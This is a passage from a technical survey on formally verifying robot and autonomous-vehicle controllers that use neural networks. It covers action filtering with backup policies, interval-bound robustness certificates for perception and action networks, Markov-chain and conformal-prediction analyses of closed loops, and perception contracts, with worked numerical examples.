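STeP had an advantage in the comparison with SmolVLA because it read the objects' positions from the simulator and so made no perception errors. On the original LIBERO tasks without constraints, STeP completed 82%, compared with a reported 97% for π0.5. On a real robot arm, where STeP used a camera, it completed more tasks without a violation than VLM-MPC-Cost in all four categories, by up to 45 percentage points.

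The controller handles deadlines poorly because it looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a deadline beyond that barely affects its movements. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can wait when it is early but can do little to catch up when it is late.

### Distribution shaping

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) presents a method that filters a foundation model's actions without changing the model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every action on a short list, such as moving ahead or turning left. The method also needs a backup policy that can satisfy the rule on its own.

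Suppose a household robot is looking for a television remote and has to reach its charger within 60 steps. A program simulates taking each possible action and then following a backup policy to the charger. It allows an action only if the simulated run satisfies the rule. At first, nearly every action passes. When the robot has only just enough steps left to reach the charger, the program blocks any action that would waste one.

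The remaining actions keep their relative probabilities. If the model gave three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first fails the check, the other two get 0.75 and 0.25. Yüksel and Aksaray show that this changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. An earlier method, SafeDec, checked only one step ahead, so it could enforce only invariants.

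In a simulated house, the robot had to find a laptop. The rule required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and to stay out of two others. The researchers tried three foundation models and two backup policies, called funnel and TGPO after the methods that trained them, with 200 runs for each combination. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot found the laptop:

| Model | Without the rule | Funnel backup | TGPO backup |
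|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, trained by imitation | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer, trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe, trained by both | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

All the filtered runs followed the rule, and none of the unfiltered ones did. Beating the 0% baseline is not much of an achievement, because the unfiltered models had no information about the rule. The differences between the models are more useful. A filter pushes the robot into situations it would not have entered by itself, and policies trained by imitation often perform badly in situations missing from their demonstrations.

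### Doing the task and keeping the rule

The next table compares completed tasks with tasks completed within the rules. Wang and colleagues report task completion and rule compliance separately, so their results give only a range for the share of runs that achieved both.

| Test | Policy | Task completed | Rule kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation, formulas used in training | Base model | 90.5% | 41.3% | 32–41% |
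| | Logic-VLA | 89.0% | 82.0% | 71–82% |
| Manipulation | SmolVLA | 35% | 47% | 14% |
| | STeP | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Household navigation | FLaRe | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | FLaRe, filtered with the TGPO backup | 95.5% | 100% | 95.5% |

A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would rank the base model slightly above Logic-VLA, and unfiltered FLaRe above filtered FLaRe. The three tests used different robots and rules, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the systems across tests. None of the systems in this section drove a car on a road, even in simulation.

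### Likely compliance and guaranteed compliance

Training lowers a network's average loss over the training data, but a network with a low average loss can still break a rule in rare situations. Testing can reveal such failures only with enough runs. To show with 95% confidence that a policy breaks a rule in fewer than one run in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a violation. The largest test of Logic-VLA had 990 runs, and a quarter of them violated the formula.

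Methods that choose among generated actions also have limitations. Zoellner and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee satisfying every formula, because their controller looks only as far as the next event. It might enter a region that the rule currently allows but from which it cannot satisfy the rest of the rule. It also predicts each proposition separately and multiplies the probabilities, which can give the wrong combined probability when propositions tend to occur together. Even with perfect scoring, these methods cannot choose a good action if all the proposed ones are bad.

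Designers often reply that a trained policy does not have to enforce the rule alone, because a shield or barrier can check its actions. A policy that already tends to follow the rule needs less correction, which matters because corrections reduced SPOC's task success by up to 22.5 percentage points. S-MSP includes a rule-based filter that makes its planned paths easier for the robot to execute. Wang and colleagues prefer to build the rule into the policy, partly because filters add computation during the drive and because it is hard to prove that a barrier for a rule with deadlines will always leave at least one permitted command.

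The proofs for GradSTL cover the loss function but not a network trained with it. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that their filtered robot always satisfies its rule if the program predicts the robot's motion exactly and the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position. Every action that passes the check leaves the robot in a state from which the backup policy can still succeed, so at least one action will pass at the next step too. The switching rule for the Turtlebot in the previous section lacked this property.

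The first assumption is hard to meet because, if a wheel slips while the robot has no steps to spare, every action may fail the check. The robot then follows the backup policy without a guarantee. The program must also have the locations of the regions named in the rule, and the house must not change. A charger satisfies these conditions, but a school bus can arrive at any time and turn on its signals. A car would therefore need a backup policy that works whatever the bus does and a perception system that detects the signals in time.

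## Proving that perception and action networks respect a rule together

A network that detects a bus's signals in one camera image can miss them in another that differs only by slight sensor noise. Testing cannot cover every possible noisy image. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks two networks and a logical rule together for all noise up to a chosen level.

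In their driving example, both networks receive the same dashcam image. An object detector outputs one probability for "red light" and another for "car ahead". An action network chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule has two parts:

`(red ∨ car) → brake`

`accelerate ↔ ¬brake`

Either hazard requires the car to brake, and the car always takes exactly one of the two actions. The method tries to prove perturbation robustness, which here means that the rule remains more likely to be satisfied than violated, however the pixels change within the chosen limit.

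### The rule as a circuit

The first step is to turn the rule into arithmetic. Replacing "or" with addition does not work, because the sum counts the case with both hazards twice. If the probability of a red light is 0.6 and the probability of a car ahead is 0.8, the probability of a hazard would be 1.4.

*Knowledge compilation* rewrites a formula so that the alternatives in every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" have no propositions in common. For example, "red light or car ahead" becomes "red light, or no red light but a car ahead". If a red light has probability 0.6 and a car ahead has an independent probability of 0.8, the formula's probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. A program can then replace "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition and "not p" with 1 − p. The result is an arithmetic circuit like those NeSyA uses to compute weighted model counts.

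For the driving rule, the circuit computes

`P(rule) = (1 − car)·(1 − red)·accelerate + brake`

The car complies with the rule if it brakes, or if it accelerates when there is no red light and no car ahead. In an example from Manginas and colleagues, the networks output probabilities of 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for red light and 0.8 for car ahead. The probability of accelerating on a clear road is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024. Adding the 0.7 probability of braking gives a 0.724 probability that the rule holds.

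The textbook definition of weighted model counting gives a different answer if it treats all four propositions as independent:

| Way to comply | All four independent | Brake or accelerate as one choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and do not accelerate | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Accelerate, do not brake, no hazard | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.007 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 |
| Total | 0.497 | 0.724 |

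The system counts the rule as satisfied above 0.5, so the two calculations disagree on whether it is satisfied. The first gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to braking and accelerating at once, and another 0.21 to doing neither. Both outcomes are impossible, because the action network ends in a *softmax*, a function that turns scores into probabilities for mutually exclusive options. The 0.7 and 0.3 describe a single choice, so 0.724 is correct. The detector's two outputs are not mutually exclusive, because an image can show both a red light and a car ahead. An engineer who uses a standard counting tool therefore has to specify which outputs belong to the same choice.

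The circuit still treats the two networks' errors as independent, although glare can mislead both at once.

### From pixels to a bound

The circuit uses only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so software can attach it to the two networks like another layer. Existing tools for verifying neural networks can then process the whole system. Manginas and colleagues used auto_LiRPA with a technique called *interval bound propagation*, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range.

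Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the values 0.50 and 0.30, each may change by up to 0.01 in either direction, and a neuron computes 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. Its normal output is 0.40. Its lowest possible output is 0.34, when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, and its highest is 0.46. Using each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's eventually gives ranges for the networks' output probabilities.

If each probability in the driving example can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the circuit gives

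| | Brake | Accelerate | Red light | Car ahead | P(rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.6–0.8 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.606–0.860 |
| Value used for the lower limit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.606 |
| Value used for the upper limit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.860 |

Because the lower limit is above 0.5, no permitted change to the pixels can bring the probability down to 0.5, so the tool certifies the image.

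### Why exact bounds are intractable

Finding the exact range is much harder. In the circuit's formula, no variable is multiplied by itself, so the result changes linearly when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Its minimum and maximum therefore occur where every input is at one end of its range. Four inputs have 2⁴ = 16 such combinations, and 40 inputs have about a trillion.

Without a compiled circuit, evaluating even one combination requires a weighted model count, which is a hard problem. Manginas and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) explains that an algorithm for such a problem has to search through exponentially many candidates and solve a hard counting problem to check each one. Compilation does the counting in advance, but the search must still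 be repeated for every image.

Even compilation can be too slow for a very large rule. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes partly compiled circuits, which leave out some of the ways to satisfy a formula and so give a lower bound on its probability. Training with only one such circuit is risky because its gradients can point in the wrong direction, so the method adds a second circuit that gives an upper bound. A lower bound above 0.5 would be enough for a certificate.

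The networks are hard to bound exactly too. Most of their neurons output the larger of 0 and their input. A solver-based verifier treats these two possibilities as separate cases, so 50 neurons whose inputs could be positive or negative have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. The solver can rule out many of them early, and given enough time it either proves the property or finds an image that violates it. Earlier neuro-symbolic verifiers did this by translating the networks and the symbolic part into constraints for a solver. According to Manginas and colleagues, these verifiers could not handle probabilistic reasoning and were too slow for large images.

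### What the intervals lose

Interval propagation is *sound*, meaning that every certificate it gives is correct, but it can fail to certify a safe image because it ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if two neurons always equal each other and lie between 0.34 and 0.46, subtracting one from the other gives 0. Interval propagation instead gives a range of −0.12 to 0.12, and later layers enlarge the error.

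The same thing can happen in the circuit. Suppose the road is clear, so the probabilities of a red light and a car ahead are both between 0 and 0.1, and the action network's output is uncertain, with brake between 0.1 and 0.6 and accelerate between 0.4 and 0.9. The lower limit is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.424, so the tool does not certify the image. That limit combines the lowest value for brake with the lowest for accelerate, which add up to only 0.5. The two values always add up to 1, so the rule holds with probability at least 0.829.

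In this case, an engineer can avoid the loss by writing the formula differently. The car breaks the rule only by accelerating when there is a hazard, so

`P(rule) = 1 − accelerate·(1 − (1 − car)·(1 − red))`

This also gives 0.724 for the original example, but on the clear road it gives a lower limit of 1 − 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.829. Two circuits that always compute the same probability can therefore certify different images. A solver that treats the ranges for brake and accelerate as independent would not help, because it would also return 0.424 for the first formula.

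### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues tested how the method scales to larger rules using a task in which a network reads several images of handwritten digits and a circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. Adding digits leaves the network unchanged but makes the circuit bigger, since the number of ways to reach a sum such as 17 rises from two with two digits to 4,335 with five.

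They compared their method with a hybrid that uses intervals for the network and an optimisation solver for the circuit. The table gives the share of test cases that each method certified when every pixel could change by 0.001:

| Digits | Intervals throughout | Intervals, then solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% |

Replacing the solver with intervals lowered the results by at most 1.6 percentage points. Most of the decline down the table also appears in the solver column, so it has other causes. One is that the network reads a single digit correctly 98% of the time, so it gets five in a row right only about 90% of the time.

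The difference in speed was much greater. With six digits, the hybrid completed less than 5% of the cases in 72 hours. When pixels could change by 0.01, it finished no cases with five or six digits. The interval method completed every experiment on one processor thread, while the solver could use up to 1,024. The solver-based verifier Marabou could not verify the combined system because it did not support softmax, and it took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone.

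### Dashcam images

For the driving test, the researchers used ROAD-R, a set of 22 dashcam videos in which annotators marked road users, their actions and their locations. They took a frame every two seconds and kept only those that followed the rule, which left 3,143 images of 240 × 320 pixels. They trained two six-layer networks on 80% of these images and tested them on the other 630 or so. The detector was 97.2% accurate and the action network 96.3%.

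The last column below assumes that pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a common convention. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

| Permitted change per pixel | Images certified | Size of the change, as a share of one brightness step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 26% |

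These changes are extremely small. Even the largest, at which the method certifies nothing, is about a quarter of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. Other common ways of scaling pixel values make a brightness step larger, so the permitted changes would be even smaller by comparison. If the networks receive 8-bit images directly, no single certificate can cover two different images. Resizing an image can create values between the steps, but real sensor noise, rain or a dirty lens changes pixels by far more than the permitted amounts.

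The 0% may only mean that the ranges became too wide as they passed through six layers. It doesn't show that the networks are fragile, since a failed proof does not produce an image that breaks the rule. Manginas and colleagues suggest two improvements. Symbolic propagation expresses a neuron's bounds as formulas in earlier values, so the bounds can account for two identical neurons cancelling out. Certified training adjusts a network so that its bounds stay narrow, and the researchers expect it to increase the provable noise level substantially. Both would have to help a great deal, because covering a change of a single brightness step requires a limit about 40 times as large as the 0.0001 in the table.

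The method is fast, at 0.09 seconds per image whatever the noise level.

### A missed red light counts as compliance

The rule compares the two networks' outputs only with each other. Suppose the light is red, but the detector assigns a probability of only 0.02 to a red light and 0.01 to a car ahead, and the action network outputs 0.99 for accelerate. The circuit computes a 97% probability that the rule holds, even though the car drives through the red light. If the detector had recognised the light, that probability would have been close to zero. Noise that hides a hazard from the detector can therefore raise the computed probability that the rule holds.

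The choice of images makes this problem worse. The researchers kept a frame only if the car was stopped with a red light or a stopped car in front, or was moving with neither. In these frames, the correct action depends only on whether either hazard is present, so the action network is in effect a second hazard detector and may well miss the same lights as the perception network. The selection also excludes every frame in which the car was still moving towards a red light, which is when the decision to brake matters most.

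This problem has a simple remedy when the images are labeled. If an annotator has marked a red light, the engineer can ignore the detector and prove that "brake" stays above 0.5 under every permitted change to the image. The remedy doesn't work on the road, because the images captured there have no labels.

A threshold of 0.5 can also certify a car that breaks the rule. Suppose the outputs are 0.6 for red light, 0 for car ahead and 0.6 for accelerate. The probability that the rule holds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is enough for a certificate. But a car that acts on the likelier answer from each network will register a red light and accelerate. A threshold of 0.75 would prevent this, because a car that accelerates at a detected hazard has a probability of at least 0.5 for each. Their product is then at least 0.25, so the rule holds with probability at most 0.75. However, this threshold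 would also reject the original example, where the probability is 0.724 and the car brakes correctly.

### From one frame to many

A certificate covers a single frame, so it cannot show that a car stays stopped behind a school bus. The direct extension is *unrolling*, which copies the networks once per frame and connects all the copies to one large circuit. At ten frames a second, a 20-second stop needs 200 copies of each network and has about 46 million pixel values as input. If each frame still took 0.09 seconds, bounding the networks alone would take 18 seconds. A circuit for an arbitrary formula over 200 frames could also be far too large to compile.

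An automaton keeps the circuit small. NeSyA's update of the state probabilities uses only additions and multiplications, so an engineer could add one copy of it per frame, and the circuit would grow in proportion to the length of the recording. The drawback is that the intervals widen with every update. Suppose a car stands behind a bus, wheel sensors confirm that it is not moving, and the probability of active signals is between 0.88 and 0.92 in every frame. The probability of *Holding* is then always in that range too, because active signals lead a standing car to *Holding* from either *Clear* or *Holding*. Simple interval propagation gives much wider ranges:

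| Frame | True range for *Holding* | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.88–0.92 |
| 5 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.75–1.08 |
| 10 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.61–1.31 |
| 15 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.497–1.59 |

After a second and a half, the tool can no longer prove that the automaton is probably in *Holding*. As on the clear road, this happens because the intervals lose the constraint that the probabilities of all states add up to 1. A verifier could enforce this constraint with linear programming, as Scarbro and Mangal's envelope shield does for beliefs, but each frame would then take longer to verify.

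Solver-based methods handled temporal rules earlier. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) studied agents controlled by recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step. For a fixed number of steps, such a network is equivalent to a larger network without memory, so they could check it against a simplified version of LTL.

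*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the driving example. Its agents perceive with neural networks and choose actions with conventional control logic. The properties are written in a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can bring about, such as "these two robots can avoid a collision for the next five steps, whatever the others do". The method translates all traces of a limited length into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables can record which of its two cases each neuron is in. If 100 neurons could go either way at each step, ten steps would need 1,000 such variables, so long traces and large images quickly become impractical. The method also does not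 calculate the probability that a rule holds.

EVENFLOW, the European project on event forecasting, produced a verification toolkit. AIoDP's *EVENFLOW innovations recognised by European Commission's Innovation Radar* (2025) attributes it to Imperial College and describes methods for verifying neural event predictors that account for how the inputs in a stream depend on one another over time. CORDIS reports that the project also tested existing verifiers on temporal data with transformer networks. The software is open source, and AIoDP's *EVENFLOW Verification Tool* (2026) presents it as a way to check that forecasts remain stable when the input changes slightly. A stable forecast can still be wrong, so proving that a "no collision" forecast does not change does not prove that the robot will avoid a collision.

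Apart from the stability checks, all these methods check only a fixed number of steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) removes that limit with a framework for full LTL, including properties without a time bound. Its agents observe only part of their environment, which can respond in more than one way. A proof of this kind therefore needs a model of the environment as well as of the networks.

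## Verifying the whole loop over time

In a closed loop, a network's errors affect which images it receives next. If it misjudges the vehicle's position, the controller steers the wrong way, and the next image shows a view the vehicle would not otherwise have had.

Suppose an aircraft taxies along a centreline, and a network reads its position from a camera once per step. A wrong reading at the centre sends the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway. A correct reading there brings it back, and another wrong one sends it onto the grass. Here are two invented networks:

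| Network | Correct at the centre | Correct at the edge | Score on a test set with 1% edge images | Aircraft leaves the taxiway within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| B | 99% | 50% | 98.5% | 39% |

A fairly reliable aircraft and a useless one differ by only half a percentage point on the test set. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for one model does not show that the whole system behaves correctly.

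Calculating the last column requires a model of the whole loop. The controller and the vehicle's motion are usually easy to model, but nobody can write down how every possible scene turns into pixels. Researchers therefore replace the camera and the network with something simpler, which may be a table of error probabilities, a bound on the error or a requirement that the error must meet.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

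A confusion matrix counts how often a network gives each estimate in each true state. Dividing a row by its total gives the probability of each estimate in that state. The controller's response to each estimate is known, so a program can calculate where the vehicle goes next:

`P(s → s′) = sum of P(estimate y | state s) over every y that makes the controller move the vehicle from s to s′`

The result is a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the probability that it reaches an error state. For the bus rule, each state would also include the automaton's state, and the error state would be *Violation*. The network's size does not matter, because the model uses only its error counts.

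Earlier work built one matrix from all the available images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, built a separate one for each environmental condition. They studied TaxiNet, the taxiing benchmark described earlier, and found that its network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The next table shows part of the two matrices, as numbers of images:

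| Light | True state | Estimate: centred, straight | Estimate: centred, turned one way | Estimate: centred, turned the other way | Estimate: off-centre, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Centred, straight | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Bright | Off-centre, straight | 45 | 39 | 3 | 475 |
| Dark | Centred, straight | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
| Dark | Off-centre, straight | 203 | 765 | 1 | 125 |

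In the dark, the network's errors are frequent and biased. It mostly reports a turn in one direction, so the controller keeps correcting for a turn that the aircraft has not made. These errors do not cancel out, as random errors in both directions partly would.

Watson and colleagues then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, if the light changes at most once, after step 20. They assumed that the aircraft starts in the stated position with probability at least 90%, and assigned the remaining 10% to the starting positions that make straying most likely.

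| Light | Start centred and straight | Start far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The single matrix gives a failure rate of 30.7% for an aircraft that fails in 3% of bright runs and 55% of dark ones, so it is wrong for both conditions. The error arises because the model treats the light as if it could change at random with every image. Using separate matrices for bright and dark conditions corrects this, but the model still omits other causes of failure that last longer than one image, such as a dirty lens.

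### Combining scenarios

A *scenario* is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. Its summary consists of a matrix A, which gives the probability of ending in each safe state, and a vector b, which gives the probability of an error from each starting state. Watson and colleagues give an example with two safe states:

| Start | End in state 1 | End in state 2 | Error |
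|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The first two columns of numbers are A, and the last is b. When one scenario follows another, the combined summary is

`A = A₁A₂, b = b₁ + A₁b₂`

The second formula adds the probability of an error in the first scenario to the probability of a safe first scenario followed by an error in the second. If the example scenario happens twice, the probability of an error from state 1 is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. From state 2 it is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21.

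The program has to compute each summary only once. For TaxiNet, computing the summaries for both kinds of light took 80 seconds, and any sequence of the two then needed only a few matrix multiplications. Without summaries, the model checker PRISM took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

An engineer often does not know how many scenarios there will be, or in what order. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the starting probabilities that still holds after any scenario. In the example, the condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The chance of an error is then at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 (the paper's figure of 0.15 is slightly too low). If no error occurs, the new probabilities are at most 0.58 for state 1 and 0.63 for state 2, so the condition holds again and the argument can be repeated. After k scenarios, the probability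 of an error is at most

`1 − (1 − 0.17)^k`

For ten scenarios the bound is 84%, and the exact worst case is 80%.

The other case study is an F1Tenth car, a racing car at one tenth of full size, which they modelled on a grid. A small network estimates its position from 21 laser distances. The car fails if it leaves the track or takes longer than 30 steps to complete a segment, so this error state includes a deadline. The bounds for segments or lighting conditions in any order are

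| System | Conditions that may occur | Bound for one scenario | Bound for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Bright | 1% | 4% |
| TaxiNet | Bright, dark | 30.6% | 77% |
| F1Tenth | Straight | 0 | 0 |
| F1Tenth | Straight, right turn | 13% | 43% |
| F1Tenth | Straight, right turn, left turn | 74% | 99.5% |

Each bound holds only for starting probabilities that meet its condition. The bound of zero for straight track is the most useful because it holds for any number of segments. The 99.5% bound gives almost no information, and a designer would either improve the left turn or keep the car off such tracks.

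Calculations for fixed sequences of track segments show how errors carry over from one segment to the next. Starting from a good position, the car fails in at most 33.8% of runs on a track with four left turns. The bound rises to 51.4% for a right turn, two straights and a left turn, but is only 6.0% if the final turn is a right. The car evidently reaches the left turn in a worse position than the one it started from, which testing each segment from a good starting position would have missed.

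Watson and colleagues warn that their models are coarse and that readers should not take the error probabilities at face value. The F1Tenth controller also always receives the correct segment type, which a real car would have to perceive.

### Error bounds that depend on position

A grid only roughly approximates a car's motion. Reachability analysis uses the continuous equations of motion instead, but it needs a bound on the perception error. Conformal prediction can provide one, but as in the section on forecasting, it is difficult to make the bound hold at every moment of a run without it becoming too large to be useful.

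One existing method computes a separate error bound for each time step. This suits errors that depend on time, but perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is. Suppose a reflective wall beside the road disturbs a laser scanner between the 20-metre and 30-metre marks. A car driving at 10 m/s passes it between seconds 2 and 3, and one driving at 5 m/s between seconds 4 and 6. If the car's speed can be anything in between, a time-based bound has to be large from second 2 to second 6, whereas a position-based bound has to be large only beside the wall.

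*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions. For each recorded run, it takes the largest error the network made in each region. Conformal prediction then turns these maxima into one error bound per region. Each bound covers every visit to its region during a run, because it is computed from the largest error over all those visits.

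The regions have to share the permitted failure probability. If the total is 5% and there are seven regions, each gets 0.71%, which requires at least 139 calibration runs. Dividing the 5% equally among 90 time steps instead would require 1,799 runs.

A program then begins with the set of all permitted starting states. At each step, it widens the network's estimate by the bound for the current region, works out every command the controller might give and computes the next reachable set. If the set overlaps two regions, the program follows each case separately. With probability at least 95%, the vehicle stays inside the computed sets throughout the run.

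These sets are enough to verify some temporal rules. If no set touches a wall, the car avoids the wall. If every state in the set at second 5 has speed zero, the car meets a five-second deadline for stopping. However, the sets may not be enough to show that a robot eventually visits its charger. Every possible run might visit it, but at different times, so no single set lies entirely at the charger.

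Waite and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to roll up one hill to gain enough momentum for the opposite one. A network estimated the car's position from images. The largest reachable set was 0.115 units wide, compared with 0.225 for the time-based method, but the computation took about five times as long. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to regions in several dimensions and added a model of an F1Tenth-style car with continuous motion. The table compares the versions of each method with the smallest reachable sets:

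| Test | Measure | Bounds by position | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 90 steps | Total width of the sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| | Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 50 steps | Total area of the sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| | Verified distance from the walls | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| | Computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

On Mountain Car, the sets were 21% smaller in total, but only with enough regions. With two regions, the total width was more than 9, far worse than the time-based result, because the largest errors in a region determine the bound for the whole region.

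On the racing car, the areas differ by only half a percent, and the extra centimetre of verified clearance is the more useful result. The car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of an estimated error. Whenever that sign is uncertain, the program has to follow both possibilities, and the cases soon number in the hundreds. Geng and colleagues merge similar cases to keep the computation manageable. Allowing 100 cases per step instead of 300 halved the computing time without reducing the verified clearance. Allowing only 25 cut the time to 49 hours but reduced the clearance to 9 centimetres.

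The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that the calibration runs used the same controller. As with the shields, a new controller needs new calibration runs. The Mountain Car images had a blur that was absent from the network's training data but present in the calibration runs. The test therefore shows that the method can handle a network that performs badly, but not that it can handle a change after calibration.

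### Perception contracts

Engineers can also begin by asking how accurate perception has to be. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes perception contracts as bounds on the accuracy of the state estimate that are sufficient to verify the closed loop.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped school bus at 50 km/h and measures the distance ten times a second. When a measurement first drops to 40 metres or less, the controller starts braking at 3 m/s² and continues until the car stands still. The car needs 32.2 metres to stop and may travel another 1.4 metres before the next measurement. It can therefore stop in time if the measured distance exceeds the true one by no more than

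`40 − 32.2 − 1.4 = 6.4 metres`

The contract requires that no measurement taken between 30 and 40 metres from the bus be more than 6.4 metres too long. It does not limit measurements that are too short, because these only make the car stop early. The contract does not mention neural networks, so the proof remains valid if engineers replace the network.

Engineers still have to test whether the network satisfies the contract. They can drive towards buses, or simulate such approaches, and compare each measured distance with the true one. They should count approaches instead of images, since errors cluster within an approach. If 3,000 independent approaches contain no violation, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of approaches of this kind violate the contract. Given the proof, the same bound applies to approaches in which the car fails to stop in time. A conformal bound can serve the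 same purpose. If it shows that the error stays below 5 metres throughout an approach with 95% probability, the car stops in time with at least that probability.

The car can still avoid hitting the bus after the network violates its contract. One measurement that is 7 metres too long breaks the contract, but the next may trigger the brakes soon enough. Watson and colleagues object that contracts cannot quantify safety once the network fails to meet them. A network that breaks its contract in half of all approaches could be nearly safe or very dangerous, and the proof cannot show which.

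Engineers then have to improve the network, make the controller more tolerant of error, or narrow the conditions in which the car may drive. Braking from 45 metres instead of 40, for example, would raise the permitted error from 6.4 to 11.4 metres. Zheng and colleagues recommend that contracts list such conditions, including sensor quality, weather and response time. They also want the perception system to report "unknown" when the conditions do not hold, so that the planner does not treat a guess as a fact.

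### A probability, a set and a conditional proof

| Method | Example of a result | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain from confusion matrices | An aircraft with a good start strays in at most 3% of runs with 40 bright steps | The error rates are right and depend only on the state and the light |
| Conformal bounds and reachability | With probability at least 95%, the car stays 21 cm from the walls for 50 steps | New runs come from the same source as the calibration runs, and the motion model is exact |
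| Perception contract | The car stops before the bus if no measurement is more than 6.4 m too long | The braking model is exact; the network may still break the contract |

The methods differ greatly in how much data they need for very rare failures. With seven equal regions, the conformal method would need about seven million calibration runs to lower the permitted failure probability from 5% to one in a million. A Markov chain can produce a probability that small from a few thousand images because it multiplies the error probabilities of successive steps. But it can underestimate the risk when something like glare causes a streak of errors, as can the interval POMDP shield. The conformal method counts whole runs, so it includes such streaks if they occurred during calibration.

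All three kinds of result depend on data that engineers collect before deployment. The data may be too sparse or too coarse even if conditions stay the same, and conditions on the road may differ from those in the data.

### Conservative perception models

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem by replacing each probability in the model with an interval, as the interval POMDP shield does. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle in 90 of 100 images taken from 30 to 35 metres away. The estimated detection probability is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.95.

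This interval covers only the average over the five metres, and the detector may do better at 30 metres than at 35. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen the interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the range. If it changes by 0.04, the interval becomes 0.78 to 0.99. A narrower range needs less widening, but it contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider to begin with.

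A model checker then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of safety over all values in the intervals. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these bounds with the chosen confidence, provided the curve does not underestimate how much detection varies within a range.

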